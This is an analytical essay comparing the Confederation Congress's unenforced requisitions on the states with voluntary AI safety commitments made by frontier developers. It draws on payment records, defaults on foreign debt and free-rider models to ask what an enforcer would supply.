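# Unenforced obligations under the Articles of Confederation and voluntary AI safety commitments without a federal enforcer

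## What is being compared, and what does it mean to lack an enforcer?

The Articles of Confederation were the first constitution of the United States. From 1781 to 1789 they joined thirteen states in a league under a single-chamber body, the Confederation Congress. Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers and sign treaties in their name, but it could not make a state pay or comply. A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to test, monitor or restrain its systems in a way that no law required. The promises that attract the most attention come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Neither the Articles, which set out the states' obligations, nor the documents containing the developers' promises name anyone who can punish a breach.

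One such promise is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 Accord), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," Trump said of the agreement, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He had earlier called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also records his praise for the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In its enforcement, the Accord is closer to the Articles of Confederation than to the present Constitution, which Trump presumably had in mind.

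### How the Articles worked

Congress agreed on the text of the Articles in November 1777, but they could not take effect until every state consented. Maryland refused to sign until the states had settled the question of the western lands, and its delegates did not complete the ratification until 1 March 1781, according to the notes to the official text that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes. Maryland was a holdout, the term in bargaining theory for a party that can block an agreement or its reform by its refusal alone.

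Each state sent between two and seven delegates to Congress, and each delegation cast a single vote. Ordinary business required seven votes. Nine were needed to go to war, make treaties, coin, borrow or spend money, set the size of the army and choose its commander. There was no national executive. One of the delegates presided over Congress, and no one could do so for more than one year in any three. A committee with a member from each state could sit during recesses. There were no general national courts either, although Congress could set up tribunals for piracy, ships captured in war and disputes between states.

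Four of the thirteen articles matter most for the comparison. Under Article II, each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom and independence" and every power that the Articles did not expressly give to Congress. Under Article VIII, each state was to contribute to a common treasury for war and the general welfare in proportion to the value of its surveyed land and the buildings on it, but the state legislatures were to lay and collect the taxes. Congress therefore worked by requisition, telling each state the sum it owed, called its quota, and waiting for the legislature to raise it.

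The division of labour was deliberate. The Revolution had begun as a protest against taxes from a Parliament in which the colonists had no seats, and leaving taxation to the state legislatures kept it in the hands of directly elected representatives. Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation*, a textbook account, adds that many state leaders wanted a weak centre in the late 1770s. Many of the architects of the Articles also thought that a general government should deal only with whole communities, a belief that *Articles of Confederation* (2006), a reference article on American federalism, traces to colonial practice. Congress therefore could not legislate for individual citizens, and if a state legislature did nothing, Congress could not collect the money from taxpayers itself.

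Article IX gave Congress the "sole and exclusive right" to make treaties, except that no commercial treaty could stop a state from charging foreigners the same duties as its own people, or from banning exports. The same article let Congress set each state's quota of soldiers and provided that this requisition "shall be binding". Article XIII required every state to "abide by the determinations" of Congress on all questions that the Articles placed before it. The Union was to be perpetual, and any change to the Articles required the agreement of Congress and of all thirteen legislatures.

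In the Articles of Confederation, the states bound themselves to pay what Congress requisitioned. People often say that Congress could only ask, which is a fair description of what happened but not of the law. James Madison, then a delegate from Virginia, argued in *Speech in the Continental Congress on Revenue* on 21 February 1783 that requisitions were "a law to the States", just as the acts by which a state complied were a law to its own citizens. He said only an earlier abuse by Congress could excuse disobedience. He spoke because members disagreed widely about the powers of Congress, and some held that it was merely an executive body that ought not to have a permanent revenue. The text of the Articles supports him on the duty to pay.

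The text lacked a means of compulsion, and Congress noticed this within days. On 6 March 1781 it asked Madison, James Duane and James Varnum to plan how to carry its decisions into effect. Their report appears in *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens* (2024), a page from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) in Wisconsin. The committee quoted Article XIII and reasoned that a duty to obey implied a power to enforce. But it conceded that "no determinate and particular provision is made for that purpose" and proposed an amendment to supply one.

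Alexander Hamilton was more sceptical about the implied power. In *Federalist No. 21*, an essay supporting the new Constitution and excerpted on the website The Great Thinkers, he wrote that the Articles suffered from a "total want of a SANCTION". Congress could not fine a state or suspend its privileges, and no clause expressly allowed it to use force. Article II made it harder to infer such a power, because it left with the states whatever they had not expressly given away. The two men disagreed about whether Congress had an implied right to coerce the states, but agreed that the states owed obedience and that no clause set out how to obtain it.

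### How a voluntary commitment differs from a contract or a statute

A contract is a promise made in exchange for money or another promise, and the other party can sue if it is broken. A statute binds everyone it covers, including those who opposed it, and usually names an agency or prosecutor to enforce it. In a purely voluntary commitment, the developer announces what it will do, but no customer, rival or regulator gains a right to make it do so.

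Some of these promises are joint, such as the 2026 Accord and the pledge that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023. Others are made by a single company, such as a safety framework, in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released or updated safety frameworks around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, as Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

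The EU has both a voluntary code and a law on labelling AI-generated content. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Commission's code of practice, but the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act are legally binding whether or not they sign. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) uses this example and warns that commitments without an enforceable standard or independent oversight invite "symbolic compliance", which signals safety but delivers little of it.

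The line between voluntary and enforceable commitments is blurry, because a public promise can have legal effects that nobody wrote into it. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and an official of the Federal Trade Commission told the Washington Post that breaking the 2023 pledge might count as deception. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner relay that report with some alarm in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*. They also relay the newspaper's caution that regulators could find it hard to hold anyone to the pledge, because it used broad language and had no specific deadlines or reporting requirements.

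### What an enforcer supplies

An enforcer here means a body outside the promising party that can establish a breach and penalize it. Enforcement requires a clear duty, a way to detect a breach, a body that judges whether one has occurred, and a penalty. An arrangement can have only some of these, and it helps to know which are missing before deciding what to add.

The duty to pay was clear under the Articles because Congress set each quota as a sum of money due by a set date. AI developers, by contrast, design their own commitments, define the risks that those commitments address and choose the criteria for evaluating them, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study that rates systems of AI governance against six conditions for legitimate authority. They also revise the commitments unilaterally, which Virginia could not lawfully do to Article VIII. When a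 developer rewrites its safety framework, whether it has broken its word depends on which version counts. The study rates the developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of its six conditions and "strained" on the other two.

Detecting a missed payment was fairly simple, since the money either reached the treasury or did not. Working out which states were behind overall was harder. Madison observed in a note to his 1783 speech that the states distrusted one another, that each believed the others owed it money overall, and that their accounts were unsettled. With AI commitments, even detecting a breach is difficult, because most of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company. The 2026 Accord asks for outside evaluators, but it sends the audits to the companies' own boards and provides for no public authority to receive them, an objection raised in *The AI "owners" are in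 and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

The Articles had one elaborate procedure for judging breaches. It covered disputes between states over boundaries or anything else, and no equivalent existed for disputes between Congress and a state that had not paid its requisitions. If the two states could not agree on judges, Congress named three people from each of the thirteen states. The parties took turns striking names from this list of thirty-nine until thirteen were left, and seven to nine of those were then drawn by lot to form a court. Any five of them could hear the case. The judgment was final even if one side refused to appear, but the Articles required only that it be sent to Congress and "lodged among the acts of Congress". They appointed no officer to carry it out.

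That leaves the penalty, which the Madison committee wanted to add. Its amendment would have let Congress use land and sea forces against a defaulting state, seize the ships and goods of the state or its citizens, and cut off its trade until it complied. Congress referred the amendment to a larger committee, which proposed something much milder in July 1781. The 2026 Accord has no penalty clause either. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If he is right, a penalty clause alone would do little, because the signatories would still decide what could be penalised.

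### Free riding and conditional compliance

Without a penalty, a party may break its word for two different reasons. The first is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that Congress asks thirteen equal states for $100 each, and that every $100 buys $260 worth of common defence, spread evenly so that each state gains $20. If all pay, each state receives $260 of defence for $100 and is $160 better off. If one state keeps its money while the other twelve pay, it still receives $240 of defence and has spent nothing. Every state has this same incentive to withhold, and if all of them act on it, there is no common defence.

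A private benefit or a penalty can change the result. A private benefit is the part of the gain from complying that goes only to the complying party. A state would pay without being forced if it expected more than $80 of extra advantage from its own payment, for example because the army would spend the money within its borders. A fine of more than $80 that was sure to be imposed would also make paying cheaper than defaulting. If only half of all defaults led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $160, so weak detection makes even a seemingly severe penalty less effective.

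The second reason is conditional compliance, which means keeping a promise only as long as the others keep theirs. A conditional complier does not want to free-ride. In the example, it would gladly pay $100 alongside twelve others, but it would lose $80 if it paid alone, and it breaks even only if at least four others pay too. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If every state thinks, as Madison reported, that it has already given more than its share, conditional compliers will stop paying even when all of them would prefer a union in which everybody paid.

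AI developers can face both temptations. They all benefit from public trust in AI, so a developer free rides when it saves time and money by skipping a costly test while its rivals maintain that trust. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes something closer to conditional compliance when it says that one lab's weaker safety standards give the others a market incentive to follow. The distinction affects the remedy, because a free rider will comply only if it would lose something by breaking its promise, while a conditional complier may need only reliable evidence that its competitors are complying. An honest auditor could provide that evidence without any power to punish.

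### How the comparison is mapped

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI developers and the thirteen states, although several writers have come close. The National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) invokes the Articles to argue against a patchwork of state AI laws, so it compares the thirteen states to today's states, not to developers. The Trustless Computing Association's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* treats the move from the Articles to the Constitution as a model for nations that want to govern AI together. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares advocates of unhindered AI development to Thomas Jefferson and advocates of central guardrails to Hamilton. The comparison with developers therefore has to draw on separate literatures about the finances and diplomacy of the 1780s and about AI policy.

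In this comparison, each frontier developer takes the place of a state, and the White House takes the place of Congress as the national body that obtains promises it has no stated means of enforcing. A safety commitment corresponds to a requisition or a treaty duty.

There are reasons to doubt this mapping. Congress consisted of the states' own delegates, whom a state could recall at any time, whereas the developers do not appoint the president. All thirteen states belonged to the Confederation, while the 2026 Accord has six signatories and leaves other developers outside. The largest difference is that Article II reserved sovereignty to the states, which had no government above them, while a company operates under federal and state law. Today's Congress can impose new duties on a company without its consent, let alone the unanimous consent of the industry. Basu notes that the Accord itself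 refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

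## How much of what Congress asked for did the states pay, and did the country default?

On 2 August 1786 Congress asked the thirteen states for $3,777,062, its last requisition before the Constitutional Convention met. This requisition is useful to follow from start to finish because its calculations and its failure are both documented. The text is in Documenting the American South, a digital collection of the University of North Carolina.

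### How a requisition worked

Congress estimated that the civil government, the army, Indian affairs, the western surveys and contingencies would cost about $447,000, or 12% of its total expenses. The rest was for debt. About $1.72 million would go to foreign creditors, including principal due early in 1787. Another $1.61 million would cover a year's interest on the domestic debt, which Congress owed to people who had lent it money during the war or had accepted its certificates as payment for their service or supplies. Congress wanted all the money by 1 January 1787, five months away.

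Congress then split the total into state quotas, ranging from $40,405 for Georgia to $645,843 for Virginia. Grubb (2008), in *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780*, says it is unclear whether Congress ever applied the land-value rule in Article VIII. Congress had no reliable valuations, and in April 1783 it voted to use population instead, counting three-fifths of the slaves. Grubb compared a series of wartime requests for money and men with modern population estimates and found that all the requests roughly followed population. Relative to population, Congress tended to ask too much of Massachusetts, Maryland and South Carolina, and too little of New York, Delaware and Georgia.

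Congress described its 1786 requisition as "obligatory on the States", and Madison took the same view of the law. The Board of Treasury, the three men who then ran federal finances, sent the requisition to each governor with a schedule of arrears and asked him to lay it before the legislature. The legislature then decided whether to levy a tax, and a federal officer in each state received the proceeds of any tax it levied.

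State legislatures responded very differently to Congress's requisitions. *Taxation and the Origins of the Constitution* (Williamson, 2021) recounts that after the $3 million requisition of 1785, some said outright that they would not try to collect the money, while Massachusetts imposed the heaviest direct specie tax in its history. *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (Johnson, 2005) reports that other legislatures sent requisitions back to Congress for amendment, and that New Jersey refused to pay any of its quota.

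Even a legislature that was willing to pay could fall short, and the Board of Treasury blamed the design of the state tax laws in the circular sent with the 1786 requisition, also in Documenting the American South. It said that legislatures mixed federal taxes with their own and relied too much on direct taxes, whose yield depended on how diligent and honest the collectors were. They also let taxpayers pay coin and paper in different proportions from those Congress had set, so any shortfall was in coin.

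### What the states paid

Congress made its largest single demand on 30 October 1781, when it voted to ask the states for $8 million for 1782. By the end of 1783 the states had paid $1,329,009 of it in specie, or about 17%. Congress then asked for the rest again in smaller amounts, according to the notes in Ferguson's *The Power of the Purse* (1961). In April 1784 it called for about $2.67 million, which would have brought total payments up to half of the $8 million. In September 1785 it called for $3 million of the remaining $4 million. By the summer of 1786 it had still not called for the last $1 million. Adding up the headline figures for these years therefore counts many of the same dollars twice and makes the states' payment record look worse than it was.

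By 30 June 1786 the states had paid about $2.71 million in specie, or 33% of the $8.2 million Congress had called for since September 1782. Counting the $742,000 they paid in certificates called indents, the share was 42%. The Board of Treasury's 1786 circular gave a higher total of $11,977,062 for Congress's requests, but that included the new demand of August 1786, which no state had yet had time to pay.

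These figures call for some caution because the Board was pleading for money when it published them, but they roughly agree with a separate estimate. According to the editors' note to a letter from the Board of Treasury to John Adams, a committee of Congress put the taxes collected between 1781 and February 1786 at $2,457,987. If anything, the Board's specie total is slightly high, because it includes $256,445 for supplies from South Carolina that an earlier agreement allowed the state to count as coin.

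Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, covers requisitions of men, currency, specie and supplies, and concludes that the states always supplied less than Congress wanted. The totals often quoted from his work are about 40% of the money and 53% of the soldiers. The Treasury's figures support the 40% but don't cover soldiers, so the 53% deserves more caution. If it is right, the states were somewhat better at supplying soldiers than money.

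The 1786 requisition raised a far smaller share than any of these averages. Johnson reports that Congress collected only $663 of the $3.8 million. An article in Financial History (2015) gives the yield as a "mere 2%", which would be about $75,000. The 2% may come from a misplaced decimal point, since $663 is about 0.02% of the total.

The states paid more than $663 after August 1786, but they were years behind, and much of what they sent went towards older quotas. In the sixteen months before that August, for example, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had received credit for payments on a requisition of September 1782. Ferguson finds that between late 1784 and 1789 the federal government's domestic income did not fall far below its domestic spending. The states were paying enough to keep a small government open, but almost nothing towards the new requisition.

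### Differences between the states

Two Treasury accounts show how unevenly the states paid. One, in Documenting the American South, is an early statement of the $8 million requisition, made when only $422,161 had come in. It lists what each state had paid and what it still owed, which add up to the state's quota. The table shows these figures alongside later receipts, with dollar amounts rounded to the nearest hundred.

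| State | Quota of the $8 million | Share paid in the early account | Specie paid, March 1785 to June 1786 | Indents credited, March 1785 to June 1786 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New Hampshire | $373,600 | 0.8% | $0 | $0 |
| Massachusetts | $1,307,000 | 7.1% | $3,800 | $222,900 |
| Rhode Island | $216,700 | 17.4% | $200 | $0 |
| Connecticut | $747,200 | 7.3% | $8,500 | $7,800 |
| New York | $373,600 | 2.4% | $22,000 | $36,900 |
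| New Jersey | $485,700 | 8.1% | $9,000 | $0 |
| Pennsylvania | $1,120,800 | 9.6% | $112,700 | $434,300 |
| Delaware | $112,100 | 0% | $3,900 | $10,000 |
| Maryland | $934,000 | 4.5% | $68,300 | $0 |
| Virginia | $1,307,600 | 2.7% | $22,800 | $29,900 |
| North Carolina | $622,700 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| South Carolina | $373,600 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Georgia | $24,900 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The early zeros for South Carolina and Georgia are misleading because both states had been feeding the Southern army and, according to a note to the account, the paperwork had not yet reached the Treasury. The account has no such note for North Carolina or Delaware.

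The later receipts, listed in a Treasury statement in Documenting the American South, were very uneven across states. Pennsylvania paid 45% of the specie received in those sixteen months, although its quotas were only about 14% of the national total. Pennsylvania and Maryland together paid 72%. Virginia, which had the largest quota in the Union, paid 9%, and four states paid no specie.

The states' ranking also changed over time. Rhode Island had paid the largest share of its quota in the early account, but it sent about $200 in coin during the later period. Maryland was below average early on and later became the second-largest payer. Any explanation of the states' behaviour has to account for these changes.

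### Payment in indents

An indent was a certificate for interest that Congress owed on its domestic debt. Suppose a Philadelphia merchant held a federal bond. Congress had no coin to pay him, so he took the bond to the federal loan office in Pennsylvania and received indents in denominations of one to twenty dollars. He could use them to pay his state taxes, or sell them to a neighbour who had taxes to pay. The state then sent the indents to the Treasury and received credit towards its quota. This discharged the interest and met part of the state's requisition without any coin reaching Congress.

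Pennsylvania used this method before Congress did. Congress had stopped paying interest on its loan certificates in 1782, and early the next year Pennsylvania began giving its own citizens state certificates for the interest and accepting them back as taxes. Congress adopted indents in 1784 to bring such schemes under common rules. Because it still needed coin for the army, the civil government and the foreign debt, it required states to pay some coin along with their indents. In 1784 a state could pay a quarter of its quota in indents if it paid the other three-quarters in coin. In 1785 Congress allowed two-thirds in indents with one-third in coin. In 1786 it required $1.33 in coin with every dollar of indents.

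Congress told its loan officers to issue no indents until a state's legislature had voted enough taxes to raise the specie, but the states wanted the indents without this condition. Ferguson found that Congress could not control the officers, who often handed the indents over anyway. One exception was New Jersey's loan officer, who suspended the issue of indents after the legislature made the state's own paper money acceptable for the federal tax, according to a committee report in Documenting the American South. The states also refused to pay interest to non-residents or to accept indents from other states, so the indents never became the national currency that Congress had hoped for.

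Old arrears made matters worse. The 1785 requisition let creditors claim their unpaid interest up to the end of 1784, but that year's taxes would redeem only a limited number of indents, the certificates issued for this interest. According to an official explanation in Documenting the American South, a state that had missed earlier requisitions would have more certificates in circulation than the new tax could absorb, and they would lose value. A creditor with more indents than he needed for his own taxes could sell the extra ones for only an eighth to a quarter of their face value.

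This makes it hard to say what percentage of a requisition a state had "paid". A dollar in indents canceled a dollar of interest that Congress owed, so it seems unfair to count it as nothing. But taxpayers could buy that dollar for as little as twelve cents, and Congress could not send it to Paris or buy food for soldiers with it. The 42% figure is better for judging whether the states discharged their legal obligations, and the 33% figure is better for judging whether Congress had money to spend.

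The records differ on how many indents the states paid in. The statement of June 1786 credits six states with about $742,000. Ferguson cites a summary from many years later that credits only Virginia, with just under $30,000, by the end of 1786. He calls the Treasury records of the period "obscure, contradictory".

In 1787 Congress stopped requiring states to send specie in order to get credit for indents. It asked for $1.2 million in specie and $1.7 million in indents as separate sums. The states promptly delivered $370,000 in indents that year and over $1 million in 1788. These late deliveries may help explain the higher estimate in a review of Johnson's book at the History Cooperative, that Congress collected about two-thirds of what it asked for before the 1787 requisition, despite a severe depression. The Treasury's figures for June 1786 do not support that estimate. If all the later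 indents count towards the older requisitions, however, the share rises to between 50% and 60%, depending on which record of the earlier indents is correct.

Some states went further and took over the debt itself. By 1786 New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland had acquired nearly $9 million in federal securities, almost a third of the principal. Pennsylvania gave its citizens state bonds in exchange for federal ones, and the yearly interest on them, about $371,000, was more than its quota of indents. None of this gave Congress coin, but Pennsylvania was hardly ignoring the national debt. Ferguson argues that such states were replacing Congress as the debtor, which worried supporters of a stronger union more than non-payment did.

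### What the country defaulted on

In these years the United States was in default to France, paid Spain nothing, and had stopped paying its own citizens in coin. Accounts that describe the country as close to default are accurate only about the Dutch loans.

The requisitions left Congress very little money for debts payable in coin. The Board of Treasury calculated in its 1786 circular that the coin received from the states over the previous two and a half years, excluding the South Carolina supplies, had exceeded the cost of running the government by $39,032.

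**France.** The French debt consisted of several loans on which interest began at different times. From November 1782 Congress owed 5% a year on 10 million livres borrowed in Holland with a French guarantee. It paid this interest until 1785 and then stopped. Interest on another 6 million livres began in 1785, and Congress did not pay it. The start date for interest on the largest loan, of 18 million livres, is less clear. Ferguson thinks the natural reading of the contract made interest payable from 1784, but Congress read it as starting in 1787. On Congress's reading, it was not yet late on that loan when it stopped paying interest on the guaranteed one.

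The first instalments of principal, 2.5 million livres, fell due in 1787 and brought the annual bill to 4.14 million livres, or about $766,000 in specie. The thirteen states had paid a total of $251,000 in specie during the sixteen months to June 1786. Congress missed the instalments of principal.

This was partly a choice, because Congress preferred to spend what it had on the Dutch loans. The French government was itself insolvent and unlikely to lend again, while Dutch creditors might lend more, or might seize American ships if Congress failed to pay them. *The French bonds* (Veru, 2021) describes how Dutch bankers and American speculators competed from 1786 to buy the American debt from France, with a real prospect that France would sell at a discount. America's bankers in Holland eventually devised a scheme to persuade France that it did not need to accept a discount.

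The Spanish debt was much smaller. Spain did not press for payment, and Congress made none. Congress still acknowledged the debt in its August 1786 requisition, which included $2,396 for interest owed on the Spanish loan.

Congress did keep up the interest on its own Dutch loans, the first of which was for 5 million guilders (about $2 million) in 1782. For some years it paid the interest by borrowing more. The Board of Treasury admitted in its letter accompanying the 1785 requisition (in Documenting the American South) that foreign loans had been covering the states' shortfalls and that these funds were now "entirely consumed". The Board doubted that it was wise or honourable "to borrow Principals for the payment of old Interest", even if anyone would lend.

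The United States came closest to missing an interest payment to its Dutch creditors in the spring of 1786. On 7 March the Board wrote to Adams, the American minister in London, that it might not get enough money to Holland in time for the interest due on 1 June. Congress had set aside $80,000 there for treaties with the Barbary powers of North Africa, and the Board asked Adams not to draw on it before that date, so that the money could go to the Dutch creditors if necessary. Congress also hired American merchants to deliver $75,000 in Holland and paid them at home, partly in paper money. Tailby (1967) studies these arrangements with private firms, which did not work well, in *Foreign Interest Remittances by the United States, 1785–1787: A Story of Malfeasance*.

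That year's interest was paid, and the Board later gave up its scruples about borrowing. Congress opened new Dutch loans of 1 million guilders in 1787 and again in 1788, and used them to pay the interest until the new federal government took over. The first repayment of principal was not due until 1793, so Congress never had to make it. If Dutch investors had refused to lend in 1787, Congress would probably have defaulted on the Dutch loans as it did on the French ones.

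Americans who held federal debt had received no regular interest in coin from Congress since 1782. They received indents, or whatever their state chose to give them. Ferguson considers the federal government solvent, or nearly so, in its domestic affairs because the states were taking care of the interest. That view is reasonable for a creditor in Pennsylvania, which backed its paper with substantial taxes, but less convincing for someone who had to sell indents at a quarter of their face value or lived in a state where they could not claim them.

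In June 1786, according to Johnson, the Board of Treasury found "no reasonable hope" that requisitions would bring in enough for the foreign debt, even if Congress paid nothing to its domestic creditors. In the circular later that summer, it warned the governors that without a more effective way of supplying the Treasury the Confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved". The Board wanted to frighten the legislatures into paying, but Ferguson judges that Congress was "poor but not desperate". Congress owned an enormous territory in the West, and he thinks that land sales could in time have absorbed all its debts. By the end of 1788, however, they had brought in only $760,000. Buyers could pay in depreciated federal securities, which reduced the domestic debt but gave Congress no coin to send to France.

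## Why did some states pay and others not?

In the sixteen months to June 1786, Pennsylvania sent the Treasury about five times as much coin as Virginia, although Virginia had the larger quota. New Hampshire sent none. Most politicians of the time thought the legislatures were unwilling to pay. Some historians think they were unable to, because their taxpayers had no coin. The difference matters for any unenforced obligation, because a penalty can persuade an unwilling party to comply but does little if the party is unable to.

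### Distrust between the states

In April 1787, a month before the Constitutional Convention met, Madison listed the Confederation's failings in a memorandum, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He put the unpaid requisitions first and expected the problem to last as long as the system did. In the seventh entry, he wrote that the drafters of the Articles had mistakenly relied on the honour and good sense of the legislatures instead of penalties, an error he attributed to enthusiasm and inexperience. He gave three reasons why states failed to comply. Every national measure falls harder on some states than on others. Each state, being partial to itself, exaggerates the unfairness or suspects it where there is none. And if the states distrust one another, none may comply even when compliance is "the latent disposition of all".

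Madison gave that last reason, conditional compliance, a legal basis in his next entry. He reasoned that if the Union was only a league of sovereign powers, a breach by any member released the others from their obligations. A legislature that wanted to stop paying could then cite any other state's arrears.

In Federalist No. 15, *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, published that December, Hamilton described how the distrust spread. At first the states complied to different degrees. Then those that had paid more asked why they should carry more than their share of a common burden, and one after another they withdrew their support. Two other delegates to the Convention gave the same account, which Dougherty quotes in his book on the requisitions. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that some states paid at first but became "equally remiss" when they found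 themselves bearing the whole burden. Edmund Randolph of Virginia said that every state had used the probable delinquency of the others as a "pretext".

A state that was willing to pay if the others did and a state that wanted to free ride would each have cited the other states' arrears as its reason for not paying. Telling them apart would require seeing what a state did when the others paid in full, which never happened.

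Massachusetts responded to default in other states by taxing more, the opposite of what Hamilton described. According to Williamson, its legislators voted their heavy specie tax because other states were giving up on the requisition of 1785 and they concluded that Massachusetts would have to lead the way to sound finance. Little of the money can have reached the Treasury by June 1786.

Madison and Hamilton also doubted that a legislature would pay to protect its reputation. Madison, writing about unjust state laws rather than requisitions, argued that concern for reputation restrains a crowd less than a single person because many people share the blame. He added that public opinion within a state is the opinion of its majority, so the people whose conduct is in question set the standard for judging it. He doubted that a Rhode Island assemblyman had ever considered how people in France or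 Holland, or even Connecticut, would view paper money. Hamilton applied the point about shared blame to the states' failure to obey Congress.

Reputation influenced some legislatures, but mainly their reputation with creditors close to home. One of the first acts of the Massachusetts government under its 1780 constitution was to move the start of repayments on its own debt from 1788 to 1785, according to an essay published by the Colonial Society of Massachusetts. The state had less goodwill towards Congress, which had been slow to credit it for the cost of a failed wartime expedition to Penobscot. Many state legislators were themselves creditors and bondholders, as Williamson notes, so the people who would judge a default on the state debt sometimes sat in the legislature.

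These explanations account for a general decline better than for the differences between states. Distrust and shared blame were present in all thirteen legislatures, as was dislike of outside control, which Hamilton thought came naturally to anyone holding sovereign power. These factors do not explain why Pennsylvania kept paying for years after others had stopped.

### The free-rider model

Economists have restated the argument without relying on the character of legislatures. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, treat what Congress bought as public goods, which, like national defence, benefit every state whether or not it has paid. They argue that rational states would not share the cost of such goods as the Articles intended.

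The reasoning fits in one line. Suppose a state is deciding whether to send Congress one more dollar. The dollar produces b dollars of benefit for the Union as a whole, and the state receives a share s of it. The payment may also bring the state a private benefit p. The state gains by paying, or at least does not lose, only if

s × b + p ≥ 1.

If b = 3 and thirteen states share the benefit equally, so that s = 1/13, a state's part of the shared benefit from each dollar it pays is 3/13 of a dollar, or about 23 cents. It will pay only if the private benefit is worth at least the other 77 cents.

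The Union gains from the dollar whenever b is more than 1. A state that gets a thirteenth of the benefit and no private gain will send it only if b is at least 13. A national army could therefore be worth many times its cost and still go unfunded. The shared benefit was surely large during the war. Dougherty (2000) recounts in *The Mystery of State Contribution* that some 10,000 American soldiers died in camp of starvation, wounds or disease. The states still sent less than Congress needed.

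The shares were not equal. If each state's share of the benefit matched its share of the $8 million requisition, Virginia would have received about 16% of it and Georgia 0.3%. With b still at 3, Virginia would have gotten back 49 cents of each dollar it paid, and Georgia less than one cent. On this reasoning, the big states should have been the most willing to pay.

The model is more realistic if b falls as spending rises, since the first regiment is worth more than the twentieth. If one state receives 20% of the benefit and another 10%, the second will stop paying once a dollar produces less than $10 of benefit, because its tenth is then worth less than a dollar. The first will continue until a dollar produces less than $5. Its payments alone raise spending past the point where the second state would stop, so the second pays nothing. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*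 (Dougherty 2000) uses the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action to reach a similar result, predicting that typically one state, or none, will contribute.

The Treasury's receipts do not match that prediction. Nine states sent at least some specie in the sixteen months to June 1786, and Virginia, despite its large quota, was far from the main contributor. Without private benefits, the model explains why the states paid too little but predicts far less than they paid.

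### What a state gained by paying

Dougherty argues that some states paid because Congress also gave them private benefits, sometimes without meaning to. *State Contributions and Private Interests* (2000) tests this with data he compiled on troop movements and debt holdings. It compares the states' contributions with how close the Continental army was to each state and how much of the public debt the state's citizens held. Both comparisons suggest that states were more likely to fill their quotas when they received private benefits.

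A state with the army nearby got direct protection for its farms and ports, and its citizens could sell the army food. A state a few hundred miles away gained much less from paying for the same soldiers. Joseph Jones, whom Dougherty quotes, complained that states exposed to danger strained every nerve while those removed from it were negligent. The theory that states paid when they benefited locally also helps explain why payments fell after the war, when the army largely disbanded.

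Debt influenced state payments through indents, the interest certificates that taxpayers could use to pay their taxes. When Pennsylvania taxed its citizens in indents, it helped pay interest to other Pennsylvanians. Little of the value left the state, so p in the formula was close to a full dollar. A dollar in coin sent to Paris brought Pennsylvania only its share of the benefit from the nation's better credit. The accounts fit this reasoning quite well. During those sixteen months, Pennsylvania sent nearly four times as much in indents as in specie, and for Massachusetts the ratio was almost sixty to one. The states also delivered indents readily once Congress stopped requiring specie alongside them.

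Maryland fits the theory less well, since it paid a good deal of specie and no indents. Either it had some other local reason to pay or its legislature took the obligation more seriously than the theory allows.

The two comparisons are also hard to read as evidence of motive, because states with either kind of private benefit tended to have more money. States whose citizens held a lot of federal debt had wealthy citizens to tax. Britain and France both spent coin in America to supply their armies, so a state near the fighting had more coin to send as well as more reason to send it. Paying in indents required no coin, so a state that was willing but short of coin might have behaved much like one that cared only about local gains.

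Data on soldiers help answer this question, because a state needed far less coin to send men than to pay its quota of money, although it often had to offer recruits a bounty. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses Congress's requests for troops to compare two views from the period. Federalists, who supported the new Constitution, claimed that state politicians put their own states first and contributed when the Continental army protected local interests. Anti-Federalists, who opposed it, claimed that the politicians contributed out of duty to the Union, to meet its needs. The results mostly favour the Federalists, but they cover only the war years and do not show why a legislature refused to send coin in 1786.

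Russell Sobel (1999) argues in *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism* that this line of research starts from a mistaken premise, because the states' payments were not poor by the standards of the time. He finds that Congress collected a larger proportion of its requisitions than the states collected of their own taxes, or than the federal government collected of its taxes when it began to levy them under the Constitution. If he is right, much of what looks like bad faith between governments was the ordinary difficulty of collecting taxes in the eighteenth century.

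Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, agrees that the states paid "sizeable resources" and calls this the real mystery, which his theory of private benefits is meant to explain. He also replies that the test is whether the states together got less of the national public goods than was best for them, which a collection rate cannot show. This seems the better test, because a government that collects a respectable share of its taxes may still be unable to repay France, as Congress was. Sobel answered that contributions from the states were imperfect but still better than direct federal taxation.

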